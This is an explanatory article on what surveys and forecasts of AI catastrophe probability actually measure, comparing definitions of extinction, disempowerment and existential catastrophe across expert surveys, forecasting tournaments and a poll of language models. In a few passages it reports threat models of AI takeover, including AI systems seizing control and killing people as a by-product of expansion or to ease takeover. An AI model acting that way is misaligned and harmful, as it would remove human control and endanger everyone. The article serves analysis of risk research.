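# What surveys of AI catastrophe probability measure, and which of their numbers can be compared

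## What does a probability of AI catastrophe refer to?

Surveys, forecasting panels, opinion polls and individual researchers all give probabilities that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe. Such a probability is informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Published values range from a fraction of 1% to 99.99%, partly because people disagree about what AI systems will do and partly because they are giving probabilities of different events.

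Three recent figures look like competing answers to the same question. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, an alignment-science lead at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A 2023 survey of AI researchers produced a median of 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median of 62% among the experts who answered in May and June 2026.

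Hubinger estimated the probability that every human would die by about 2036. The researchers estimated the probability that advanced AI would turn out "extremely bad" for humanity in the long run, with extinction as the example and no end date. The panel estimated the probability of an AI-driven incident that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050, so a cyberattack that did enough damage would count even if nobody died.

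### Hubinger's statement and its retellings

Hubinger's figure comes from a short post on X that TechSpot dates to 9 September 2026. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and written that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger said Coxon was correct and put his own estimate at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

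The event, everyone dying, is about as precisely defined as events in such estimates get, but the probability and the time period are less precise. "More than 10%" is a lower bound, so it could mean 11% or 60%. Coxon's "end of the decade" falls around 2030 and Hubinger's "next decade" ends in 2036, so the two publicly agreed while referring to different periods. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reported 10% rather than more than 10%, and added the phrase "without proper safeguards", which is not a condition in Hubinger's post. The phrase makes the number a conditional estimate, a probability that assumes something else happens.

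Other people in the same exchange named other events. Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". A day later, Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted the safety researcher Paul Christiano on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which people could survive. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed Hubinger's estimate alongside those of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as if all four had answered the same question. But Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, describes Amodei's number as the chance of a "catastrophic outcome". Scribner also notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or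 humanity's loss of control over society.

### The outcomes people name

Five terms cover most of what surveys and commentators ask about.

- Extinction is the end of the human species. Some forecasting questions count it as having happened once fewer than 5,000 people are alive.
- Disempowerment means that humanity survives but loses control over its own future.
- An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems seize control from humans, whether or not many people die.
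- A global catastrophe, in the Forecasting Research Institute's usage, is the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. At today's population that is over 800 million deaths.
- An existential catastrophe is the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses "x-risk", the common abbreviation of "existential risk", to mean only extinction by AI (Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*). This is much narrower than the meaning the philosophers who shaped the term gave it.

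AI takeover and mass death are also separate outcomes. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* explains that AIs with effectively all power, and no motive or outside incentive to keep people alive, would end up killing everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. Killing large numbers of people might also make a takeover easier. But AIs misaligned enough to seize power might still care slightly about human survival, or might expect someone else to compensate them for keeping people alive. A probability of takeover therefore doesn't imply a particular death toll, and someone who thinks takeover is likely may still think extinction is unlikely.

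### Existential catastrophe

This is the hardest of the five terms because its definitions don't specify a number of deaths. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom's 2013 version specifies that the extinction must be premature and that the potential is for "desirable future development". *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) gives a shorter definition of the catastrophe itself, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and divides it into extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia.

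What is "potential", though? Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, tries out several readings. Suppose it means the best future that is still possible. Then a worldwide dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown has destroyed no potential, since the best future remains possible, and yet such a regime is exactly the sort of event the term is for. She concludes that potential is best understood as expected value: the value of each possible future, multiplied by its probability and added up. On her preferred definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroys a large fraction of humanity's expected value. Leaving permanence aside for a moment, the test is

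V₀ − V_C > α × (V₀ − V_X)

where V₀ is the expected value of the future as things stand, V_C is its expected value if event C happens, V_X is its expected value if humanity goes extinct at once and painlessly, and α is the "large fraction". Greaves would accept 90% for α, or 50%. V_C has to capture what the event causes, as opposed to what it reveals. If people discover that a dictatorship can never fall, the discovery is terrible news, but the catastrophe happened when the dictatorship took over.

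Suppose, for illustration, that V_X is 0 and V₀ is 100. Suppose also that AI systems take control and never hand it back, but look after eight billion people well for as long as the Earth lasts. Humanity never settles other worlds or does whatever else it might have chosen to do over millions of years, and the AI systems create nothing of value instead. If that future is worth 5, humanity has lost 95% of the value it could expect, so the event passes the test at either threshold. Bostrom calls futures like this "crunches", in which human life continues but its further development is permanently thwarted.

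A plague that killed half of humanity would be the worst thing that has ever happened, but if the survivors rebuilt over a few centuries, nearly all of the long future's value would remain. If the plague brought a one-in-ten chance of permanent collapse, the expected value of the future would fall from 100 to about 90. At the 50% threshold, the plague would count as an existential catastrophe only if it made recovery less likely than not.

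The difference between severity (how bad an outcome is while it lasts) and permanence (whether, and how soon, humanity could recover) separates the two cases.

| | Humanity can recover | Humanity cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
| **Extreme harm while it lasts** | A plague kills half of humanity and the survivors rebuild | AI systems kill every human being |
| **Limited harm while it lasts** | A cyberattack on a power grid kills 50 people | Billions live contentedly but never regain control of their future |

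Bostrom's own grid sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity ("endurable" or "terminal"). The intensity scale does not separate severity from permanence, because a terminal outcome is one that either annihilates its victims or cripples them irreversibly. He classes a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years as endurable, though he calls it extremely horrible. Greaves separates severity from permanence with a deliberately unrealistic case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people who live in torment during this century, after which everything returns to normal. The loss of value could match that of extinction. Whether this counts as an existential catastrophe depends on whether the definition separately requires permanence, and she leans towards requiring it.

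One can object that calling a world of contented people a catastrophe is perverse. Greaves has some sympathy with a related complaint, that "existential" is an odd word for events that do not end anyone's existence, and she keeps it mainly for continuity with earlier writing. The bigger difficulty for surveys is that the definition includes a value judgement. Two respondents may expect the same futures with the same probabilities, but if one sets α at 50% and the other at 90%, a future worth 30 on the scale above is an existential catastrophe only for the first, and they will report different numbers. Respondents' views on population ethics also matter. Some people do not regard the absence of future generations as a loss, or care far more about preventing suffering than about adding happiness, and Greaves grants that her use of extinction as the benchmark for badness may not work for them.

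On these definitions, the probability of existential catastrophe can be lower than the probability of human extinction. Bostrom's definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Greaves argues that the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by another kind of being, including an artificial one, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the successors are intelligent and sentient. Somebody who expects AI to kill everyone and then build a flourishing civilisation could consistently give a high probability for extinction and a low one for existential catastrophe. Probably few respondents think this way, but researchers cannot identify them from a survey that asks only about existential catastrophe.

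### What kind of number it is

All of these figures are subjective probabilities, meaning degrees of belief, because AI has caused no past catastrophes of this kind from which to calculate a frequency. Bostrom defends such numbers with the example of the first atomic bomb test, before which there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but he argues that there was still a risk in the subjective sense, and that people have to base decisions on the best estimate available to them. Hinton has himself given a figure of 10% to 20%, but Scribner quotes him as saying that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

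A survey then has to summarize many beliefs in one number. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, and the mean is their sum divided by how many there are. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 90%, the median is 5% and the mean is 21.6%, because the 90% answer raises the mean without changing the median. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median was 5% and the mean was 9%.

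Many of the questions also ask about a composite outcome, which occurs if any one of several events, called components, occurs. The 62% figure is for a composite, since either 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage would be enough. Marks's "extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" and existential catastrophe on Ord's account are also composites. Readers can easily misread a composite when they don't see its definition. Scribner's article on how AI might kill everyone includes a chart in which experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5%. The study behind the chart, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, included in its definition of catastrophic harm more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or harms such as the collapse of democratic norms or privacy.

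For any one consistent person, the probability of a composite is at least as high as that of its likeliest component:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

A group's median probabilities for two mutually exclusive outcomes do not necessarily add up to its median for "either outcome". Suppose one person gives 10% to A and 0% to B, another gives 0% to A and 10% to B, and a third gives 0% to both. The medians for A and B are both 0%, but the median for "A or B" is 10%. A reader therefore cannot calculate the combined median from the separate medians, or the separate medians from the combined one.

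### When two numbers have nothing in common

Some pairs of estimates can be compared because one event includes the other. Anyone who puts more than 10% on AI killing all humans by 2036 must also put more than 10% on an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths by 2050. Hubinger could accept the panel's 62% without changing his own estimate, but he could hardly accept 5% for an extremely bad long run, since that would include everyone dying by 2036. The probability of the broader event sets only an upper limit on that of the narrower one, so a panel member who answered 62% might put extinction by 2036 at 50% or at one in a million.

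Two numbers can also be connected by a scale on which people agree how much worse one outcome is than another, for instance how many 50-death accidents would be as bad as a global catastrophe. Two numbers are incommensurable when no shared event or agreed scale connects them, and a gap between them is then not evidence that one person is more worried about AI than the other.

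## What have surveys of AI researchers and safety specialists asked?

An earlier version of the question behind the researchers' median of 5% appeared in a questionnaire from 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked 549 people to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, would exist at some point. Respondents then rated its overall long-run effect on humanity by dividing 100% among five options, from "Extremely good" to "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The questionnaire received 170 responses, a rate of 31%, and the mean for the worst option was 18%.

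That mean covers four groups with very different views. The mean was 24% among people who had attended conferences on general AI, 18% among people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 8% among the 100 most cited AI authors, and 6% among members of the Greek AI association. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that the first two groups came from, and those groups also responded at much higher rates (65% and 49%, against 29% and 10%). If each group had counted equally, the overall mean would have been 14%.

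People also cite the paper for its "about one in three" chance that the outcome is bad or extremely bad. This figure adds the 18% to 13% for "on balance bad". The two percentages can be added because they are means, not medians, but the total combines existential catastrophe with a future only somewhat worse than neutral.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The biggest source of extinction estimates from AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in a journal in October 2025) reports the 2023 round. The team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, offered them $50, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Of those contacted, 2,778 people, or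 15%, responded.

All respondents received a five-option question very similar to Müller and Bostrom's. The question concerns the long run and assumes that HLMI will exist. The 5% median and 9% mean are for the probability respondents gave its worst option, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and 38% of respondents gave that option at least 10%.

HLMI now means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is far more demanding than the older version's condition of matching a typical human in most professions. The words in brackets now give an example of the category instead of naming it, so one respondent can include a permanent worldwide dictatorship under "extremely bad" while another counts only outcomes about as bad as everyone dying. A comparison of the two surveys should at least use the mean from each, 18% and 9%, rather than 18% and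 5%.

The median for "extremely bad" was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues offered the same five categories to people who had published at two of the same conferences. Grace and colleagues report that 524 of the 2,652 people contacted took part (20%), and that their median for "extremely bad" was 2%.

In 2023, 85% of recipients didn't answer, and people already alarmed about AI may have been more likely to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* helps check this by comparing respondents by how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. On the survey's separate extinction questions, the median was 5% among those who had thought about it little or very little and 9% among those who had thought about it a lot. A sample with more of the second group would probably produce a higher median, but that group isn't the reason the median reaches 5%.

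### A higher median for a narrower event

Those separate questions all concern "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Grace and colleagues wrote three versions and randomly assigned one to each respondent. They did not tell respondents in any version to assume that HLMI will exist.

| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
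|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Every future that fits the loss-of-control question also fits the general one, because if humanity dies out from failing to control its AI systems, then AI advances have caused human extinction. The general question also covers other futures, such as one where a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus that kills everyone. A consistent person therefore can't give loss of control the higher probability. Since respondents were randomly assigned a version, the loss-of-control group should have had a median no higher than the general group's, but its median was 10%, against 5%. The medians were also 10% and 5% in 2022, in groups of 162 and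 149 people.

The doubling of the median makes the inconsistency look bigger than it is. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median moved from 5% to 10% once more than half of respondents gave at least 10%. The share who did so was only four percentage points higher in the loss-of-control group. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so the effect is modest but unlikely to be due to chance.

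Naming a specific cause may have made the outcome seem more likely by making it easier to picture. Some respondents may also have read the question as "if humans cannot control advanced AI, how likely is that to cause extinction?" Their answers would then be conditional estimates, which could reasonably be higher than unconditional ones. We can't tell from the survey how much each of these contributed.

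People who considered only the next 100 years gave a lower mean than people with no time limit, as logic requires, and fewer of them answered 10% or more. AI Impacts argues from this version that if researchers put the risk at 5% within a century, they must put it at 5% or more for all time. By the same argument, the 10% figure for loss of control would imply at least 10% for AI advances in general, but the 1,321 people who answered that question had a median of 5%. Such inferences are safe for one consistent person but can fail between groups who saw different wordings.

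### Did "extremely bad" mean extinction?

Grace and colleagues noticed that the medians on the extinction questions were close to the median for "extremely bad". They cautiously suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined may have involved extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

The means are evidence against this, since they were 9% for "extremely bad" and between 14.4% and 19.4% for the extinction questions. If extinction and permanent disempowerment are extremely bad, the "extremely bad" category must be at least as likely as they are, and assuming that HLMI will exist should if anything raise its probability. Nearly all respondents answered both types of question, so a difference between samples can't explain the gap. The answer format may well explain it, because respondents had to divide 100% between "extremely bad" and four other options but answered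 the extinction questions separately. Some respondents may also regard certain kinds of disempowerment as only somewhat bad. On either explanation, the similar medians are weak evidence about what people were picturing.

The answers also changed differently over time. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances was nearly unchanged, at 15.7% and then 16.2%. The 2022 figure for extinction comes from only 149 people and could be off by a few points. Still, if respondents had the same events in mind both times, the two means would probably have fallen together. Counting how many respondents gave a higher number for extinction or disempowerment than for "extremely bad" would be a more direct test, and the anonymised responses are public.

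Even if the inference worked, it would only link one composite outcome to another. AI Impacts says it is unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and thinks there is some evidence that the share is low. Some respondents wrote in outcomes other than extinction, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about other problems. The 5% is therefore a median for extinction or something comparably bad. The survey did not collect a probability for extinction alone, so news reports that call the 5% the chance of human extinction are incorrect.

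### The 2024 round and a survey from autumn 2026

AI Impacts ran another survey round in 2024. Its FAQ, written after the 2023 paper came out in a journal, lists the 2024 results as "coming soon". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used the 2023 answers as the benchmark for human experts.

A newer survey of AI researchers appeared that same month. More than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). People can hold this policy preference for reasons that have little to do with extinction, such as unemployment or cyberattacks. Someone might want a halt while putting the probability of extinction at 1%, or oppose one while putting it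 at 20% because they think a halt would only help less careful developers.

The rise from 35% in 2023 to more than half in this result may partly reflect a change of question. In 2023, respondents chose which speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose slower progress while 39% chose faster. That is a different question from whether they endorse a slowdown or a stop.

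### People who work on AI risk

Researchers who specialise in AI risk give much higher probabilities, though the surveys of them are much smaller. In May 2021, a two-question survey went to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at organisations including OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. Forty-four replied (roughly 38%).

Both questions concerned a future whose overall value is "drastically less than it could have been", with no date and no number of deaths. They differed in the cause:

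- For "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", the median was 20% and the mean about 30%.
- For AI systems not doing what "the people deploying them wanted/intended", the median was 30% and the mean about 40%.

Some people's answers to the two questions differed far more than these averages suggest. One person answered 20% to the research question and 90% to the other, explaining that enough technical research is necessary for a good outcome but nowhere near sufficient. The same person can therefore have two very different values of p(doom) for the same outcome, depending on which cause the question names.

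The outcome itself is close to Greaves's account of existential catastrophe as a large loss of expected value, with "drastically" serving as her threshold, and it caused similar problems. One respondent pointed out that the phrase could describe either the destruction of the world or a wonderful future that could have been even better, and gave a number somewhere between those for the two readings. Another answered 50% to the question about AI systems but thought the figure would be about 15% on a narrower reading. Few readers would guess that the 50% includes futures in which nobody builds dangerous AI. It does so because, if a near-perfect future requires very advanced AI, a world that never builds such AI also loses most of its potential value, and its AI systems have in a trivial sense failed to do what people wanted.

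In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and existential-risk work, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The published results cover the 59 people who agreed to share their answers. Their median answer was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

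The summit question looks closest to the version of the 2023 question with a 100-year limit, which had a median of 5%. The summit question ends in 2100 instead of 2123, which should make its number lower. But it does not mention AI, so extinction through a nuclear war or a natural pandemic would count. One attendee said that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technological progress, and gave nuclear war as the example. The question also doesn't require disempowerment to be "severe" and similar to extinction, and attendees disagreed about what disempowerment meant.

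Even so, the gap is probably mainly due to who answered. Many attendees had chosen their careers because they already thought these risks were serious, which would raise the median however the question was worded. The composite also hides disagreement within the group. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future need not be bad.

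### Plausibility and worry

People arguing about extinction often cite two other surveys of researchers, although neither collected probabilities. In 2022 Michael and colleagues surveyed people who had published at computational linguistics conferences. Grace and colleagues report that 327 people out of a target population of 6,323 took part, or about 5%. Of the participants, 36% agreed that it is plausible that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war".

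The 36% is the share of respondents who agreed that such a catastrophe is plausible, so it doesn't measure how likely they thought it was. A researcher who puts the probability at 2% might agree, and so might one who puts it at 60%. The benchmark also concerns only severity, so a respondent could agree without expecting any permanent loss. In one respect the statement is narrower than the 2023 questions about "future AI advances", because the AI system's own decisions must cause the disaster. It might not cover an attack by someone who used a chatbot's advice to make a biological weapon.

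A team at University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question: "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into about fifty topics. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse and 8.8% for misinformation. AI Impacts, which runs the competing survey, puts the UCL survey's response rate at 4%. Karanam sees the results as correcting media coverage of extinction, and concludes that researchers mostly worry about more immediate problems.

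That conclusion is about salience, meaning what comes to mind first when people think about AI. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% but sees fake videos every day might well write "misinformation". A colleague who puts it at one in a thousand might still write "human extinction", because nothing else would be as bad. Their answers would wrongly suggest that the colleague thinks extinction is more likely. The 3.4% also counts only people who named the topic unprompted, so it gives no estimate for everyone else.

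The 2023 Expert Survey found widespread concern about AI alongside a low median probability, 5%, of an extremely bad long-run outcome. Grace and colleagues asked roughly half of their respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues add that a scenario may cause concern because it is disastrous, likely, or both, and that their results can't separate these reasons.

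The UCL figure is somewhat fragile even as a measure of salience, because it depends on how the team divided up the topics. "Alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) are separate categories from existential risk (3.4%). Together the four total 10.4%, almost as much as malicious use, the top category. This total is an upper limit, since some answers probably fall under more than one topic, and many worries about control have nothing to do with catastrophe. But the Expert Survey's composite includes permanent disempowerment, so its 5% and UCL's 3.4% cover different outcomes as well as measuring different things.

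### Reusing the 2023 wording

Two projects in 2026 put the Expert Survey's general question, about "future AI advances", to new respondents. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked it at a talk that Nate Soares gave at Harvard in March. Soares is president of MIRI and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 completed the survey both before and after the event. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

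The obvious explanation for a number so far above 5% is that respondents had chosen to attend an event about a book with that title. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this, but they also changed the question. They told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so the answers are conditional estimates. A person who expects governments to step in before a disaster could consistently answer 5% to the original question and 50% to this one.

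They also replaced the blank for a number with seven ranges. The lowest was "Under 5%", labelled "very unlikely or impossible", and the middle one was 40–60%, labelled "roughly a coin flip". A respondent with no firm view could easily choose the middle range. The ranges also exaggerate the talk's effect. When Kestin and Soares represented each range by its midpoint, the median rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer.

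In November 2026, Kauk put the same question, word for word, to 241 large language models from 33 developers. The median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among the 1,321 researchers who had answered the question, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. More expensive models tended to give higher estimates, from about 7% for a typical cheap model to 13% for a typical expensive one.

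The models' prompt contained the original question plus requests for a 90% interval and a choice among four causes of catastrophe, each described with examples. The models therefore produced their numbers with a list of ways AI might destroy humanity in the prompt, while the researchers' question came with no such list. The models chose loss of control in 88% of their answers.

Kauk considers it unlikely that the models' answers are independent judgements, since the models may have learned from the same published estimates and gone through similar training. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. The narrow spread of their answers may therefore not mean that they have converged on something human experts still dispute, and counting the 241 models as additional experts would partly mean counting the 2023 researchers again.

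## What do forecasts with numerical thresholds show?

Forecasts with numerical thresholds define an outcome by something people can count, such as deaths, dollars or the number of humans still alive. Everyone then estimates the same event, and someone can later check whether it happened. By contrast, the researchers who gave 5% for an "extremely bad" long run did not have to specify what they were picturing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in its 2022 tournament expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, a forecast that anyone will be able to check in 2031.

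Thresholds based on deaths leave out some of the outcomes people worry about most. They don't cover a permanent loss of human control in which people still live comfortably, and they don't measure whether the survivors of a catastrophe ever rebuild.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were "superforecasters", who have an unusually accurate record on questions that resolve within about two years, and experts on various global risks. They forecast the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and tried to persuade each other. The institute offered bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and accurately predicting other people's forecasts. It is testing whether skill at predicting others' forecasts is an early sign of reliability, since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 for decades.

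The tournament asked about both global catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dead within five years) and extinction (fewer than 5,000 people alive). Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give these medians for AI as the cause:

| Group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Catastrophe ÷ extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 4.0 |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 5.6 |

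In almost any scenario, a catastrophe would come before extinction, though an exception would be a slow decline in births, with no five-year period in which a tenth of humanity died. The ratios therefore suggest that the experts gave an AI catastrophe about a one-in-four chance of ending in extinction, and the superforecasters a little less than one in five.

The experts' median probability of extinction from AI was 7.9 times the superforecasters'. The experts' median probability that AI would kill a tenth of humanity was 5.6 times as high, so the groups mainly disagreed about whether such a catastrophe would happen. They differed by a factor of only 1.4 on whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction. These are ratios of medians, so the typical individual's ratio could be different.

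The superforecasters appear to consider AI catastrophes more likely than catastrophes in general to end in extinction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, their median forecasts were 9% for a catastrophe from any cause and 1% for extinction from any cause. Their AI figure is about 24% of the total for catastrophe but 38% of the total for extinction.

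Four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views, and did so more freely when they wouldn't soon learn how accurate their forecasts were. The overestimation fits that explanation fairly well. The extreme long-run forecasts are weaker evidence for it, because someone who expects dangerous AI systems to arrive in the 2040s should give low numbers for 2030 and high ones for 2100.

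The experts were also an unusual group. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that about 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI extinction is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. In a related survey of the public, which commenters also discussed, asking for odds instead of percentages made estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants would be less susceptible to this, but the effect on them is unknown. Even when a numerical threshold defines an event precisely, people can be very unsure how small a probability to give it.

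These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. They predate ChatGPT, and both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress. The experts expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters expected it in 2035, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

### Sceptics and concerned experts

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a follow-up with 22 people. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the probability of AI extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were researchers whom the organisers expected to put it above 10%. The organisers chose the two groups for their disagreement, so the gap between them does not measure how divided experts are in general.

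The main question was how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the median forecast was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned group.

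The million-year condition gives permanence a numerical threshold, but it excludes permanent outcomes that are not collapses. The researchers wanted to stay closer to Ord's definition but could not find satisfactory criteria for an unrecoverable dystopia. One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to AI takeovers that people survive, at least for a time, and put about 10% on a takeover without extinction. The forecast fell even though this person was no more confident that humans would stay in control.

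Participants also had to interpret the numerical thresholds. One sceptic lowered their forecast after working out that output below $1 trillion would imply the deaths of at least 85% of the population. Participants had to decide what counted as caused by AI as well. In a related question, about the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within five years, a catastrophe counted as caused by AI if it would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. Another sceptic noted that this would probably include a nuclear war that broke out because AI had shifted the balance of power. They found it hard to imagine any disaster on that scale, other than an asteroid strike, in which AI played no major part.

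On that 60% question, the median was 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the concerned group, which were eight times and 1.6 times their respective medians at the higher threshold. The gap between the two groups' medians grew from about 20 percentage points to 31, but the ratio of the concerned group's median to the sceptics' fell from 167 to 32.

### A wider outcome or a longer horizon?

The two groups came much closer on a composite outcome over the next thousand years, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. The composite covered extinction, a fall in population to below half its 2023 level, and very low well-being, in each case because of AI or its misuse. Low well-being meant a score below 4 out of 10 for life satisfaction in the median country. (In 2020–2022 the median country was Bolivia, with 5.7.)

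This question has a wider outcome and a much longer horizon than the main question. Rosenberg and colleagues also collected forecasts for the composite by 2100, so readers can compare forecasts that differ only in outcome or only in horizon.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned | Gap in points | Concerned ÷ sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 | 167 |
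| Wider composite by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 27.4 | 4.6 |
| Wider composite by 3023 | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |

When the gap between the groups is measured in percentage points, all of the convergence comes from the longer horizon. Widening the outcome pushed the groups 7.5 points further apart, and extending the horizon then brought them about 17 points closer. When the gap is measured as a ratio, the wider outcome accounts for about three quarters of the convergence on a logarithmic scale. Both calculations are correct. The gap in points is more useful for judging how much expected harm the groups disagree about, and the ratio for judging whether one group considers negligible what the other considers likely.

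The longer horizon raised the sceptics' forecasts much more than the concerned group's. The sceptics' median rose by roughly 30 points, about 7.5 from the wider outcome and 22 from the extra centuries. For the concerned group, the wider outcome added 15 points and the longer horizon only 5. The sceptics put 12% on the composite occurring between 2100 and 2200 and 20% on the following eight centuries, compared with 3% and 1% for the concerned group. The concerned group seems to have expected that the outcome would either happen this century or probably not happen at all.

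These splits are approximate because medians need not add up. The sceptics' medians for the three periods total 39.6%, but their 70% median for "none of these in the next 1,000 years" leaves only 30%. Changing the horizon before the outcome might also give a different split, but this can't be checked because the study has no thousand-year forecast for existential catastrophe alone.

The two groups agreed less about which bad outcomes were likely. For this century, the sceptics put most of their probability on low well-being, while the concerned group put most of theirs on extinction. By 2100, the sceptics' medians for the two low-well-being outcomes total 6.5%, with another 1% for a halving of the population and less than 0.1% for extinction. The concerned group's corresponding figures are 3%, 5% and 15.5%. The study doesn't break down the later centuries this way, but if the mix stayed similar,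 the 30% and the 40% would refer to largely different futures. The wording also doesn't require low well-being to last, so a temporary period of it could count towards the same total as extinction.

The researchers tried to measure disempowerment separately by asking when AI would displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". The median year was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics, three of whom answered "never". The question covers a loss of control without any deaths, but some participants did not think such a future would necessarily be bad, so an answer can't be read as a date for a catastrophe.

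### Two thresholds for the same panel

The institute now also runs *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and other experts, as well as superforecasters and the public. In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the same panel received questions about a small AI disaster and a global one. This removes one of the main difficulties in comparing surveys, which is that different people answer each one.

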